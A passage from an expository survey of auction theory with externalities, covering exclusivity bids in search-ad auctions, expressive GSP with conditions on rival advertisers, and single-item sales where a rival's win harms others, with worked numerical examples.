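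A guarantee of half of VCG's revenue is weak when that revenue is low, as it can be. Gupte and colleagues consider one advertiser who would pay $100 to appear alone and two who accept one neighbour and value a place at $90 and $80. VCG shows the latter two and charges them $20 and $10, although the first advertiser would pay more than $30 to have the page alone. If all three values were $100, the two winners would pay nothing, because each winner's presence leaves the total value to the other advertisers unchanged at $100.

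Ghosh and Sayedi conclude that the good properties of GSP in the standard model are "very possibly no more than a fortunate coincidence". They suggest that designers of richer auctions might do better to start from scratch than to extend GSP.

### Bidding on the layout of the page

Advertisers might want many things from a page's layout besides appearing alone. At about the same time, Muthukrishnan (2009), in *Bidding on Configurations in Internet Ad Auctions*, proposed that advertisers' bids should determine the layout, which the seller usually decides. Google filed a patent application that year, Muthukrishnan's *Advertisement Slot Configuration* (2010), with an example in which four advertisers bid, per thousand times the ad appears, for a place on a page with one, two or three ads.

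| Advertiser | One ad | Two ads | Three ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $152 | $100 | $50 |
| B | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| C | $30 | $40 | $15 |
| D | $22 | $30 | $10 |
| Total of the winning bids | $152 | $150 | $75 |

The page with one ad has the highest total, so A appears alone. A pays the least that would still have won it the page, just over $150, but $100 of that comes from its own bid for the page with two ads. If A had bid nothing for that page, the best alternative would have been B and C for $90, and A would have paid just over $90. So A has a reason to understate what a shared page is worth to it, as in GSP2D.

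In the 2009 paper's auction, each advertiser submits only one bid and the largest number of ads it will accept. An advertiser can therefore set a limit of, say, three ads, which it can't do with Ghosh and Sayedi's bids. However, it can't state a lower value for a page with more ads. Gupte and colleagues prove that if losers bid at least their values and nobody overbids, the equilibria are efficient and produce at least as much revenue as VCG. If advertisers overbid, value and revenue can both fall to half.

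In one example, an advertiser would pay $100 to appear alone. A second advertiser values a place at $50, a third values one at almost nothing, and both accept one neighbour. The second bids $100 and the third bids $50, so they win the page, with the second paying $50 and the third paying nothing. The third advertiser's overbid keeps the page shared. In ordinary GSP with equal slots, overbidding has no such use because no one is bidding to have the page alone.

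### Search engines that sold exclusivity

Yahoo patented GSP2D, and in 2011 Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing launched a programme called Rich Ads in Search. Sayedi, Jerath and Baghaie (2018), in *Exclusive Placement in Online Advertising*, believe the programme used GSP2D. When a user searched for a trademark, its owner could bid to have the only ad above the results. Bing's revenue rose for some keywords and fell for others, and it suspended the programme in 2016, calling the suspension temporary. Google also tried showing one ad per page and stopped.

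Sayedi and colleagues explain the mixed revenue results by two opposing effects. Rivals bid more for shared slots to keep the trademark owner from taking the space alone, which raises revenue. The owner bids less for a shared slot so that it can get the space alone for less, which lowers revenue.

One of their numerical examples has two slots above the results and one beside them. For every 100 clicks that a lone ad above the results would get, the three slots get 70, 50 and 10. The owner values a shared click at $4.20, and its rivals value one at $4, $3 and $2. Ordinary GSP earns $380. The table shows what happens with the extra bid, depending on the owner's alone value.

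| Owner's value for a click when alone | GSP2D shows above the results | GSP2D revenue | VCG shows above the results | VCG revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | two ads | $380 | two ads | $380 |
| $3.86 | two ads | $460 | two ads | $380 |
| $4.20 | the owner only | $340 | two ads | $380 |
| $5.00 | the owner only | $340 | the owner only | $440 |

GSP2D's revenue drops abruptly just above $3.86, when the owner stops bidding for a shared slot and takes the space for itself. An owner who values exclusivity highly therefore brings in less money than one who is nearly indifferent. At $4.20, the outcome is also inefficient, because the page's ads are worth $460 in total with the owner alone at the top and $524 with two ads there. The $3 rival overbids at $3.86, but this is safe because it pays only the $2 bid below it.

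Sayedi and colleagues looked for these effects in Bing's records. They compared 39 trademark searches on 15 July 2014, before the owners joined the programme, with the same searches on 15 July 2015, covering 114,052 auctions in total. Owners who bid for exclusivity had cut their shared bids by 46%, and the other advertisers had raised theirs by 33%. Revenue rose for 24 of the searches and fell for 15. The bids moved in the directions the theory predicts, but the data has no comparison group of searches without the programme, so other changes during the year may explain part of the movement. The researchers call the evidence only directional.

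They recommend VCG with the extra bid, under which an advertiser gains nothing by understating either value. They prove that in their model it never earns less than ordinary GSP does in its lowest-revenue envy-free equilibrium. A platform whose advertisers now bid above that level could therefore still lose money by switching. Switching is feasible, since the Russian search engine Yandex moved from GSP to a VCG-style auction in 2015.

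Advertisers can also buy exclusivity outside search. Sayedi and colleagues report steady demand for it in display advertising (banners and similar ads on ordinary web pages), where sellers mostly negotiate these deals by hand. *On Optimal Auctions for Mixing Exclusive and Shared Matching in Platforms* studies platforms that can match a customer with one firm or several, such as those that sell sales leads. It looks for auctions in which firms do best by truthfully reporting what each kind of match is worth to them.

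*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) designs auctions for ads inside answers written by a language model. Its mechanism first screens out ads with low bids or low relevance, since such ads can worsen both the answer and the total value. For each part of the answer, it then chooses the set of ads with the highest total value, whereas an earlier mechanism needed a fixed number of ads. The number of ads therefore varies with the bids, as in Muthukrishnan's auctions, but this mechanism models how ads affect one another through their click-through rates, which it assumes to be proportional to their relative relevance.

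An advertiser that bids for exclusivity cannot choose which other ads to exclude. Sayedi and colleagues point out that Lexus may want to appear alone if the other advertiser is Acura, a fellow luxury brand, but care less if it is Kia. To exclude Acura, Lexus would have to buy the whole page and outbid Kia as well.

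## Advertisers who refuse to appear with a named rival

If Lexus could name Acura in its bid, it could keep Acura off the page without also outbidding Kia. Constantin and colleagues design an auction for such bids.

### Conditions attached to a bid

Each advertiser submits a bid per click and a list of conditions. Each condition forbids one combination of a slot for the advertiser and a slot for one other bidder, for example "if I am in slot 2, B must not be in slot 1". On a page with three slots, an advertiser that wants to appear only above B needs three conditions, which forbid B in slot 1 when the advertiser is in slot 2 or 3, and B in slot 2 when the advertiser is in slot 3. An advertiser that refuses to appear with B at all forbids every combination of their slots. An advertiser can also limit its own slot, as in the auction that Aggarwal and colleagues designed for brands that accept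 only the top of the page, or refuse to appear with anyone, which amounts to a bid for exclusive display.

A click is worth its full value to an advertiser if all the advertiser's conditions hold, and nothing otherwise. The conditions apply only when the advertiser's own ad appears, so an advertiser can't use them to influence pages that don't show its ad.

The paper's example is a search for sports shoes. Each of two shoe companies refuses to appear below the other, because it expects users to assume the higher ad is for the better brand and only bargain hunters to click the lower one. They can't both be on top, so at most one of them appears. A general retailer refuses to appear only when a shoe company has the top slot, because it then expects clicks from curious people who won't buy.

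### The expressive GSP auction

Constantin and colleagues call their auction expressive GSP, or eGSP. It fills the page from the top.

1. For each slot, an ad is eligible if placing it there would break neither its own conditions nor those of the ads already on the page.
2. The highest eligible bid gets the slot.
3. Each winner pays, per click, the lowest bid that would have kept it in its slot.

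Suppose two slots get 100 and 70 clicks. Two shoe makers value a click at $10 and $9 and refuse to appear together. Two online stores value a click at $6 and $5 and also refuse to appear together. If everyone bids truthfully in ordinary GSP, both makers win, and their clicks are worth nothing to them.

In eGSP, the $10 maker gets the top slot. This makes the $9 maker ineligible, so the $6 store gets the second slot, for a total value of $1,000 + $420 = $1,420, the highest possible. The $10 maker pays $9 a click, because if it bid less, the $9 maker would take the top slot and the $10 maker would drop off the page. The $6 store pays $5, because if it bid less, the $5 store would replace it. These truthful bids are a Nash equilibrium. The $6 store could move up only by paying $10 a click, and neither losing advertiser could get a slot without paying more than a click is worth to it.

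### Can ordinary GSP settle?

Constantin and colleagues argue that ordinary GSP may have no pure equilibrium, meaning one with fixed rather than random bids, when advertisers have such conditions. Their proof uses two slots and two pairs of mutual rivals, like the makers and the stores. The $10 maker must bid at least $9, because otherwise the $9 maker could bid $9 and take its place. Likewise, the $6 store must bid at least $5, so the maker gets the top slot and the store gets the second. But the $10 maker makes at most (10 − 5) × 100 = $500 in the top slot, and it would make 10 × 70 = $700 in the second if that slot cost nothing. So it bids less than the store, which lets the $9 maker outbid it, and the bids start changing again.

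The second slot is free only if the losing bidders bid nothing. Suppose instead that the $5 store bids $5, the $10 maker bids $10, the $6 store bids $6 and the $9 maker bids nothing. The $10 maker pays $6 and makes $400, more than the (10 − 5) × 70 = $350 it would make in the second slot. The $9 maker can't gain by entering, because outbidding an ad in ordinary GSP only moves it down one slot, so the other maker would still be on the page whichever slot the $9 maker took. Neither store can gain by changing its bid either. These bids are therefore a pure equilibrium of ordinary GSP. Since the example meets every condition in the proof, the proof doesn't establish its claim.

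Ordinary GSP still handles the conflict badly because nothing in the auction determines which maker stays away. It is also an equilibrium for the $9 maker to bid $9 and the $10 maker to bid nothing. In eGSP, the $10 maker can always remove the $9 maker by outbidding it.

### Envy when bidders have conditions

Constantin and colleagues adapt their swap and replacement comparisons to these conditions. Let winner i hold a slot with xₛ clicks and pay pᵢ per click, and winner j hold a slot with xₜ clicks and pay pⱼ per click.

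- A winner imagines a swap. For every other winner j with whom i could trade places without breaking i's conditions, xₛ(vᵢ − pᵢ) ≥ xₜ(vᵢ − pⱼ).
- A loser imagines a replacement. For every winner j whose slot i could take without breaking i's conditions, once j has left the page, vᵢ ≤ pⱼ.

This test is so demanding that no Nash equilibrium of the auction with makers and stores passes it. In the truthful equilibrium, the $10 maker makes $100 in the top slot. In the store's slot at the store's price it would make (10 − 5) × 70 = $350, so it envies the store. Changing the prices doesn't remove the envy. The $9 maker would replace the $10 maker at any price below $9, so the top slot must cost at least $9 a click. The $10 maker then makes at most $100 and envies the store unless the second slot costs more than $8.57 a click, which the store would not pay. The other possible pages also fail the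 test.

But the $10 maker cannot get the second slot for $5. If it bid less than the store, the $9 maker would take the top slot and the $10 maker would not be shown.

The test also accounts for only one side's conditions. In the earlier hotel example, suppose A refuses to appear with the cheaper hotel B, but B has no objection to A. In eGSP, A gets the top slot for $6 a click and the car rental firm C gets the second slot for free. VCG gives the same page and payments. But B would like C's slot at C's price, and A's refusal doesn't count in B's comparison, so the outcome fails the test. The paper's existence results avoid this problem because they concern mutual refusals.

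### Reserve prices and the existence of equilibria

Constantin and colleagues prove that if refusals are mutual and each bidder has at most one, eGSP has an envy-free equilibrium that is also a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if each bidder can have any number of mutual refusals, envy-free bids still exist but need not be a Nash equilibrium, unlike in the standard model, where they always are.

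The proofs replace the losing bidders with reserve prices, the minimum prices a seller sets. Earlier work had shown that GSP still has an envy-free equilibrium when each bidder faces its own reserve price.

1. Run eGSP with everyone's true values and conditions. Only the winners of this trial run will compete for the slots.
2. Give each winner a reserve price just above the highest value among the rivals that it was the first to shut out. A winner that shut nobody out has no reserve price.
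3. Find an envy-free equilibrium of GSP among the winners with these reserve prices. Its bids become the winners' bids in eGSP, and the losers bid their true values.

In the example, the reserve prices are just above $9 for the $10 maker and $5 for the $6 store. The proofs then show that eGSP produces the same page and prices, because each loser's bid has the same effect as the reserve price. This requires that winners with a common rival keep their order from the trial run, since the reserve price applies to the winner that excluded the rival first. They do keep that order in the equilibrium with reserve prices.

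Step 3 and the definition test for envy differently. In step 3, a bidder taking another slot would pay that slot's price or the bidder's own reserve price, whichever is higher. The $10 maker would therefore pay $9 a click in the second slot and make $70, less than the $100 it makes on top, so it envies nobody. The first theorem holds under this test but, as the makers and stores show, is false under the definition. The test with reserve prices is also more sensible, because it uses the price the maker would have to pay to keep its rival out.

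### Envy-free bids that are not an equilibrium

In the second theorem, a loser can have several rivals on the page, and the reserve price can then disappear when a bidder moves. Constantin and colleagues illustrate this with three bidders who value a click at $8, $6 and $4. The $4 bidder and each of the other two refuse to appear together, but the $8 and $6 bidders are willing to.

In the trial run, the $8 bidder gets the top slot and shuts out the $4 bidder, so it has a reserve price of $4. The $6 bidder has no reserve price, because its rival has already been excluded. Suppose the slots get 100 and 40 clicks and everyone bids truthfully. The $8 bidder pays $6 per click and makes $200, whereas it would make $160 in the second slot at its reserve price of $4. The $6 bidder gets the second slot for free. The bids are envy-free in the version with reserve prices.

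But the $8 bidder can do better by bidding $5. The $6 bidder then gets the top slot and itself shuts out the $4 bidder. The $8 bidder gets the second slot, pays nothing because nobody else is eligible for it, and makes 8 × 40 = $320. This deviation is profitable whenever the second slot gets more than a quarter of the top slot's clicks, and the bids stay envy-free as long as it gets less than half.

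The test in the definition rejects these bids because, at the second slot's actual price of zero, the $8 bidder would gain $120 by swapping. But that test also rejects every equilibrium of the auction with makers and stores, while the other version accepts bids that will not last.

The auction itself has a better Nash equilibrium, which is envy-free in both versions. If the $6 bidder bids $3 and the others bid their values, the $8 bidder pays $4 a click and makes $400. It can't get the second slot any more, because if it bids less than $4, the $4 bidder takes the top slot and shuts out the other two. The $6 bidder gets the second slot for free and makes $240, and it would have to pay $8 a click to move up.

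This difficulty can't arise when each bidder has at most one rival. Only one winner keeps any given loser off the page, so that loser returns whenever the winner bids too little, whichever slot the winner is aiming for. Constantin and colleagues leave equilibria for other advertiser conditions, such as "only above B", to future work. Rao, one of those colleagues, continues the work in a doctoral thesis, *Incentives Design in the Presence of Externalities* (2015), and again proves the existence of equilibria only under certain conditions.

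### Do advertisers report their conditions truthfully?

In eGSP, as in ordinary GSP, bidding one's true value isn't always best. But Constantin and colleagues prove that an advertiser that bids no more than its value can't gain by lying about its conditions, whatever the others do. The conditions must be downward-monotonic, meaning that an advertiser that rejects a slot on a given page also rejects every lower one. "Only above B", "never with B" and "only in the top two slots" all have this property.

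The proof shows that an advertiser can't gain by lying about its conditions. If the lie leaves it in the same slot, its price doesn't change, because its conditions don't affect other advertisers until it is on the page. If it adds a false condition and loses the slot, it can't win a lower one either. If it hides a true condition, the only extra slots it can win are ones where that condition fails, and clicks there are worth nothing to it.

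An advertiser can also gain by falsely claiming other conditions. Suppose three slots get 100, 90 and 81 clicks, and the bidders value a click at $60, $40 and $10. The $60 bidder gets the top slot at $40 a click and makes $2,000. If it falsely claims that it doesn't want the top slot, it gets the second one at $10 a click and makes $4,500. It could make the same profit by bidding $30 instead.

The same holds for soft conditions, where a click loses only part of its value if a condition fails. Misreporting a soft condition can benefit an advertiser, but the advertiser can always do equally well by reporting its conditions truthfully and adjusting its two bids.

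A different payment rule would make truthful bids best but give advertisers a reason to hide their conditions. For each click, the rule charges a bidder the lowest bid at which it would have won that click. Suppose two slots get 100 and 90 clicks, and two bidders value a click at $30 and $20. If the $30 bidder says it must appear above the other, it would get no clicks with a bid below $20, so it pays 100 × $20 = $2,000. If it hides this condition, it would get 90 clicks even with a bid of zero, so it pays $20 for each of the other ten, or $200. It gets the top slot either way, and in eGSP it would pay $2,000 in both cases. This is essentially the only payment rule that makes truthful bids best when the auction fills the slots greedily, so no such auction can make it best for advertisers to report both their bids and their conditions truthfully.

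VCG would do so, but it needs the page with the highest total value. eGSP also can't always produce VCG's payments. Constantin and colleagues show this in an earlier version of the paper, using the same three slots and bidders who value a click at $40, $30, $20 and $10. The $30 and $20 bidders refuse to appear together. VCG shows the $40, $30 and $10 bidders. The $30 bidder pays $20 a click for keeping the $20 bidder off the page, while the $40 bidder above it pays only $3.90 a click. In eGSP the top ad pays at least the bid of the ad below it, so it can't cost less per click than that ad.

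### Finding the best page

If advertisers can refuse each other, finding the best page is again the independent set problem. The earlier version of the paper proves that, for "only above" conditions, the problem remains hard even when each bidder names at most two rivals and is named by at most two. The case in which each bidder names only one rival is open, and a platform could easily impose that limit.

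The greedy method can lose much of the value. Suppose the slots get 100, 80, 64, 51.2 and 40.96 clicks, each 80% of the one above. Four brands each bid $10 per click and refuse to appear below a discounter, which bids $10.10. The greedy method puts the discounter on top, so none of the brands appear and the page is worth $1,010. With the brands above the discounter, it would be worth about $3,366.

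For such conditions, and for mutual refusals, the greedy page is worth at least

1 / (1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵈ)

of the best page's value. Here δ is the ratio of clicks between neighbouring slots, and d is the largest number of bidders that object to the same advertiser. With δ = 0.8 and d = 4, the guarantee is 29.7%, and the discounter's page achieves 30%. If each bidder has just one mutual rival, the greedy page is the best one. A platform can limit how many rivals an advertiser names, but it can't easily limit how many advertisers name the same rival, and the guarantee depends on the latter.

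Constantin and colleagues state the guarantee for every kind of condition, but it fails for refusals that go only one way. Suppose one advertiser bids $10.10 and refuses to appear with five others, which bid $10 each and have no objection to it or to each other. At most one bidder objects to any given advertiser, so the guarantee under the formula is 56%. The greedy method gives the first advertiser the whole page, which is again worth about 30% of what the other five would produce. That advertiser pays $10 a click, the same as if it had refused only one of them, because the price covers only the harm to the highest bidder it keeps out.

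The hardness results matter less when the page is short. If each bidder names at most d rivals and is named by at most d bidders, the best page with m slots uses only ads from the (d + 1)m − 1 highest bids. With four slots and d = 2, that leaves 11 ads, which can fill the page in 7,920 ways. A computer can check them all, so a platform could use VCG. *Combinatorial Auctions with Conflict-Based Externalities* (Cheung, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) reports that Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina had solved the problem exactly with integer programming, charged VCG payments, and measured running time and revenue on Yahoo data.

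Cheung and colleagues look for fast methods with a guarantee that depends on Δ, the largest number of rivals that any bidder refuses, which a platform can limit. Their simplest method is a lottery that admits each bidder with probability 1/(2Δ), removes any admitted bidder that refuses another admitted one, and runs an ordinary auction among the rest. A bidder refuses at most Δ rivals, and each is admitted with probability 1/(2Δ), so the chance that any of them causes its removal is at most a half. Each bidder therefore reaches the auction with probability at least 1/(4Δ). Bids don't affect the draw, so the whole mechanism is truthful about values if the ordinary auction is truthful. But with Δ = 1 the lottery guarantees only a quarter of the best value on average, whereas the greedy method loses nothing if the refusals are mutual.

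A soft condition, where a rival's presence lowers the value of a click, can be converted into hard conditions, where bidders refuse to appear together. Suppose Hotel A's clicks are worth $10 without B on the page and $4 beside it. Hotel A becomes two bidders that refuse each other. The first is worth $10 a click and refuses B, and the second is worth $4 a click and accepts anyone except the first bidder. The best page has the same total value as before, so a method for hard conditions can find it. The conversion doesn't by itself make truthful reports the best strategy, because one advertiser now controls two bids.

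### When another ad helps

In the cases so far, other ads could only harm an advertiser. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Second Price Auctions with Value Externalities*, study ads that can benefit other advertisers instead. For example, an ad for a Dell laptop also benefits Microsoft and Intel, which supply its software and processor. In their model, an advertiser gets some value, possibly zero, from a click on each rival's ad, but always more from a click on its own. It pays only for clicks on its own ad.

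In this model, ordinary GSP always has a pure equilibrium with one slot but may have none with several. The paper's counterexample has four advertisers and two slots that get equally many clicks. The table shows the most each advertiser would pay per click to have its own ad on the page instead of another's, which is the difference between its values for the two ads.

| Advertiser | Instead of A's ad | Instead of B's ad | Instead of C's ad | Instead of D's ad |
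|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | $4.60 | $7.00 | $2.00 |
| B | $7.00 | – | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| C | $3.00 | $5.00 | – | $4.50 |
| D | $4.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 | – |

The slots are equally good, so the top ad's owner can always bid less, move to the second slot and pay the third-highest bid. In equilibrium, both winners must therefore pay the third-highest bid. This price must be high enough that no loser wants to replace the second ad, and low enough that neither winner would rather give up its slot to the highest losing bidder. Suppose C's ad is on top, B's is below it and D has the highest losing bid. The price must be at least $4.60 to keep A from replacing B, but above $4.50, C would rather let D's ad appear in its place. If A has the highest losing bid instead, C would rather give up its slot at any price above $3. All the other arrangements fail for similar reasons.

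Even when an equilibrium exists, ordinary GSP can be inefficient, because advertisers can't bid for an ad that isn't theirs. Suppose five firms compete for one slot and the fifth firm's ad is worth $1 a click to each of them, $5 in all. The first firm's ad is worth $1.02 a click to that firm and nothing to the others. If the first firm bids $1.02 and the others bid nothing, it wins for free, and nobody gains by outbidding it because they would have to pay $1.02 a click. With n advertisers and one slot, the price of anarchy is n.

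Ma and colleagues therefore multiply each bid by a weight, which is the ad's total value to all advertisers divided by its value to its owner. If no advertiser gets more than half as much value from a rival's ad as from its own, the price of anarchy is then at most 2 with one slot and 4 with several. These bounds assume that a pure equilibrium exists, which they leave open for several slots. The platform has to estimate the weights, but click records don't contain the values needed to calculate them.

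Their model builds on *Coopetitive Ad Auctions* (Hoy, Jain and Wilkens, 2012), which lets several firms bid on the same ad. Hoy, Jain and Wilkens found that in a Google search for "samsung intel laptop", Intel paid to place its ad above a Samsung ad for laptops with Intel processors. VCG lets the firms combine their bids but may collect nothing. If four firms each value a shared ad at $1 and a fifth values its own ad at $2.90, the shared ad would still win if any one of the four dropped out, so none of them pays.

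Hoy and colleagues propose a first-price auction for a single slot, in which the ad with the highest total bid wins and each of its backers pays its own bid. They select equilibria with a condition they call cooperative envy-freeness. For every losing ad, the firms that back the winning ad but not the losing one must together bid at least as much as the losing ad is worth to the firms that back it but not the winning one. Otherwise, the losing ad's backers could raise their bids together and win. Since no firm bids more than its value, the winning ad then has the highest total value. In the example, the four firms pay $2.90 in total.

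The condition rules out equilibria in which losing bidders fail to coordinate, such as the one in which two $75 advertisers lost the whole page to a $100 rival. But it assumes that a group of losing bidders will act together, which is a stronger assumption than that a single bidder will not pass up a better slot.

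## Selling one item to rivals who are harmed when another wins

Before search ads became a large market, economists were already studying auctions in which one bidder's win harms its rivals. They specify each bidder's payoff for each possible winner, without using envy, then ask how much the seller can earn and whether the outcome is efficient. Most of this work concerns a single item, such as a patent, a company or the only ad above a page of search results.

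*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models this kind of sale. If buyer i gets the item, it gains vᵢ and every other buyer j loses hᵢⱼ, which can differ for every pair. If the seller keeps the item, all the buyers get zero. A buyer can't avoid the loss by not bidding. This differs from the hotel example, where hotel A got nothing from a page without its ad, whichever ads appeared. But the assumption fits the owner of a brand name, who can lose visitors to a competitor's ad even if the owner doesn't advertise.

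### No single willingness to pay

Buyer j would pay up to vⱼ + hᵢⱼ, its own value plus the loss it avoids, to keep the item from buyer i. If the seller would otherwise keep the item, buyer j would pay at most vⱼ. The most it will pay therefore depends on who it thinks would win instead.

*Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) shows that when a firm's loss depends on which rival wins, one auction can have several equilibria with different winners. Suppose a patent is worth $10 million to each of three firms (these numbers are not from the paper). Firms 1 and 2 are close competitors. If either wins, the other loses $6 million and firm 3 loses $4 million. If firm 3 wins, firms 1 and 2 lose $2 million each. Firms 1 and 2 would therefore each pay up to $16 million to beat the other but only $12 million to beat firm 3, which would pay up to $14 million to beat either of them.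 In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, there is an equilibrium in which firm 1 or 2 wins at $16 million and another in which firm 3 wins at $12 million, ignoring differences of one bid increment.

| Firms 1 and 2 fear | Winner | Price | Payoffs of firms 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| each other | firm 1 or 2 | $16 million | −$6 million, −$6 million, −$4 million |
| firm 3 | firm 3 | $12 million | −$2 million each |

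In the first row, firms 1 and 2 bid against each other until winning is as bad as losing. All three firms would prefer the outcome in the second row. If the firms' values differed and each cared only about winning, the one with the highest value would win in every equilibrium.

Bidders may also not know who their strongest rival is. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999), in *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, study buyers who privately know their own value and what they would lose to each rival. If the buyers are otherwise alike, each one's bid in a second-price auction is its value plus its average loss across its rivals. Suppose an ad slot is worth $10 to Lexus, which would lose $8 if Acura got it and nothing if Kia did. Lexus bids $14, although it would pay $18 to beat Acura and only $10 to beat Kia. Even so, no other auction that takes one bid from each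 buyer and always sells the item earns the seller more.

### Staying out of the auction

Suppose A values an item at $5. B has no use for it but loses $8 if A gets it. In a second-price auction, B bids $8, wins, and pays $5. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest that this explains some "sleeping patents", which firms buy and leave unused.

Suppose there is also a firm C, in the same position as B. One of them has to outbid A, and each would rather the other did. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, use this case to show that there may be no equilibrium in which all the buyers are sure to take part. Suppose they all do, and B wins for $5 while C bids nothing. B would do better to stay out, because C would then face A alone and outbid it, and B would be safe without paying anything.

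Staying out has this effect only if B leaves before the auction and C knows it. C bids nothing because it expects B to stop A, so if B entered and quietly bid zero, A would win. A firm can leave by missing an entry deadline or by not paying a required deposit.

A firm that expects to lose can also gain by leaving, because its presence may frighten a dangerous rival into bidding more. Jehiel and Moldovanu's example is the 1992 fight for the mineral water company Perrier. The French food company BSN competed with Italy's Agnelli family, the owners of Fiat, and feared them more than it feared Nestlé. BSN sold its Perrier shares to Nestlé and let Nestlé win.

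Laboratory experiments have found this kind of free riding. In *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities* (Hu, Kagel and colleagues, 2013), two regular bidders faced an entrant whose win would harm both. In an open ascending auction, the regular bidders dropped out before the price reached their value for the item. *An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that bidders fail to coordinate when a third bidder's win affects them both.

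### Charging a buyer who gets nothing

In the example with A and B, it is efficient for A not to get the item, because A would gain $5 and B would lose $8. The seller can keep the item and charge B for doing so. Jehiel and colleagues' rule does this, with a cent added or subtracted so that nobody is indifferent.

1. If A and B both take part, the seller keeps the item. B pays $8 and A pays nothing.
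2. If B stays out, the seller sells the item to A for $5.

B would lose $8 by staying out and loses a cent less by taking part, so it takes part. The seller earns $8 instead of the $5 it would get from a second-price auction. B's payment now depends on the loss it would suffer by staying out, not on how much A would pay.

In an ordinary auction, a buyer that stays out gets zero whatever the rules are. Here, B loses $8 by staying out if the seller would then sell to A, and nothing if the seller would keep the item. So the seller's rules determine how much a buyer can lose by staying out, and the seller earns most by setting rules that give each buyer that stays out its worst possible outcome.

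Let Hⱼ be the largest loss that any rival could cause buyer j by winning. If everyone knows everyone's payoffs, the most that a seller can earn is

H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ + max{0, maxᵢ(vᵢ − Σⱼ hᵢⱼ)}

The last term is the highest total value the buyers can get, where the total is zero if the seller keeps the item. In the example, the formula gives 8 + max{0, 5 − 8} = $8. With C added, it gives $16, because B and C each pay $8. If only the winner could pay, the seller would earn at most $8.

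No rule can earn the seller more than the sum above. Buyer j can always stay out and lose at most Hⱼ, so it won't accept a payoff below −Hⱼ, and the payments add up to the buyers' total value minus their payoffs. Jehiel and colleagues' rule reaches this limit, apart from a cent per buyer. Taking part is best for each buyer whatever the others do, so the rule has only one Nash equilibrium. The outcome is also efficient, because the seller collects everything above the buyers' worst payoffs and so wants the total to be as large as possible. The result requires that the seller can't charge buyers that refuse to take part or force the item on them.

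The paper's title refers to the nuclear weapons that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia didn't want the weapons but feared that other countries would buy them. Both rewarded Ukraine for giving them up, and the US pledges for 1994 included $350 million for dismantling them.

The seller must also be able to keep its word, because once B has paid $8, the seller would like to sell to A for another $5. Ukraine could commit by destroying the weapons, but few sellers can commit so clearly. Threats can also lack credibility. If A had no use for the item but would still harm B by owning it, the seller would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

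Buyers' payoffs are often private, which limits what the seller can do. In another of Jehiel and colleagues' examples, each of two buyers privately knows its own value for the item and the loss it would cause the other by winning. All four numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The seller's best auction sells to the buyer with the higher value, but only if that value is at least 3/4. The threshold would be 1/2 if neither buyer could harm the other.

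A buyer with a value below 3/4 never gets the item but still pays 3/8. If this buyer refused to take part, the other buyer would certainly get the item, and the one who refused would lose 1/2 on average. If it takes part, the other buyer gets the item only a quarter of the time, so it loses 1/8 on average from the harm plus the 3/8 it pays, which is also 1/2. The seller earns about 1.11 on average, more than the item could be worth to either buyer. Without the harm, the best auction would earn about 0.42.

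The outcome is no longer always efficient. A buyer with a value of 0.8 gets the item even if it would cause a loss of 1, while a harmless buyer with a value of 0.7 doesn't. The seller can take only the average harm into account, because it can't get buyers to reveal how much harm each of them would cause.

### Harm that only the winner knows about

A seller who cares only about efficiency faces the same problem. If each buyer knows what it would gain or lose under every possible winner, VCG finds the efficient outcome, as it did for a page of ads. But suppose hotel B plans to cut its prices next month, and hotel A doesn't know. If winning is worth the same to B with or without the cut, B prefers the same bids either way under any auction rules, so the outcome can't depend on its plan. If the efficient winner does depend on that plan, no auction can always choose the efficient winner.

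*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) proves this for any information that affects other bidders but not the bidder who has it. The paper assumes that bidders' information is independent. It also proves a less obvious result for information that affects both that bidder and others.

Suppose the seller chooses between outcomes X and Y. A bidder knows its value for each, s for X and t for Y, and another bidder also gets s under X. The first bidder's choices depend only on s − t, so it behaves the same way when s = t = 1 as when s = t = 2. But these payoffs add 2s − t more to total value under X than under Y, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Suppose that, leaving out the s that the other bidder gets under X, everyone else's total value is 1.5 higher under Y than under X. Then Y is efficient in the first case and X in the second, but no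 payment rule can make the first bidder behave differently in the two cases.

When each bidder has several kinds of information, an efficient mechanism can exist only if those kinds have the same relative weights in the bidder's own payoff as in everyone's combined payoff. This requires an exact numerical coincidence, unless each bidder's information affects only its own payoff. When each bidder knows just one number, a much weaker condition is enough. The outcomes whose value to the bidder rises most as the number rises must also be those whose total value rises most.

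Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, got around the result for cases where bidders observe their payoffs before they settle the payments. The seller chooses an outcome from the bidders' initial reports, then sets VCG payments from the payoffs they report afterwards. Jehiel and Moldovanu object that bidders have no reason to report those payoffs truthfully, because each bidder's report changes only what others pay, and that payoffs may take a long time to appear. In an ad auction, sales might appear within days, but perhaps only to the advertiser.

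### Why the core can be empty

When bidders are harmed by a rival's win, there may be no outcome in the core, meaning one that no group of participants could improve on by making its own deal. This can happen even if everyone knows everyone's payoffs. In an ordinary auction, as *Core-competitive Auctions* (2015) points out, the core always contains the efficient outcome in which each winner pays its full value, because no other group can offer the seller more.

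Harm to bystanders changes this. Suppose any group of participants in the example with A and B can make a private deal.

- If nobody buys or pays anything, the seller and A both gain by trading at $3.
- If A buys the item for $3, B can offer the seller $6 to keep it instead.
- If B pays the seller $6, A and B both gain by agreeing not to buy, with B paying A $1. The seller gets nothing.
- If B pays A $1, the seller and B both gain if B pays the seller 50 cents instead.

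The last step leads back to the situation where B pays the seller, so the cycle of deals never ends. Raising A's price doesn't help, since B would pay up to $8 and A at most $5.

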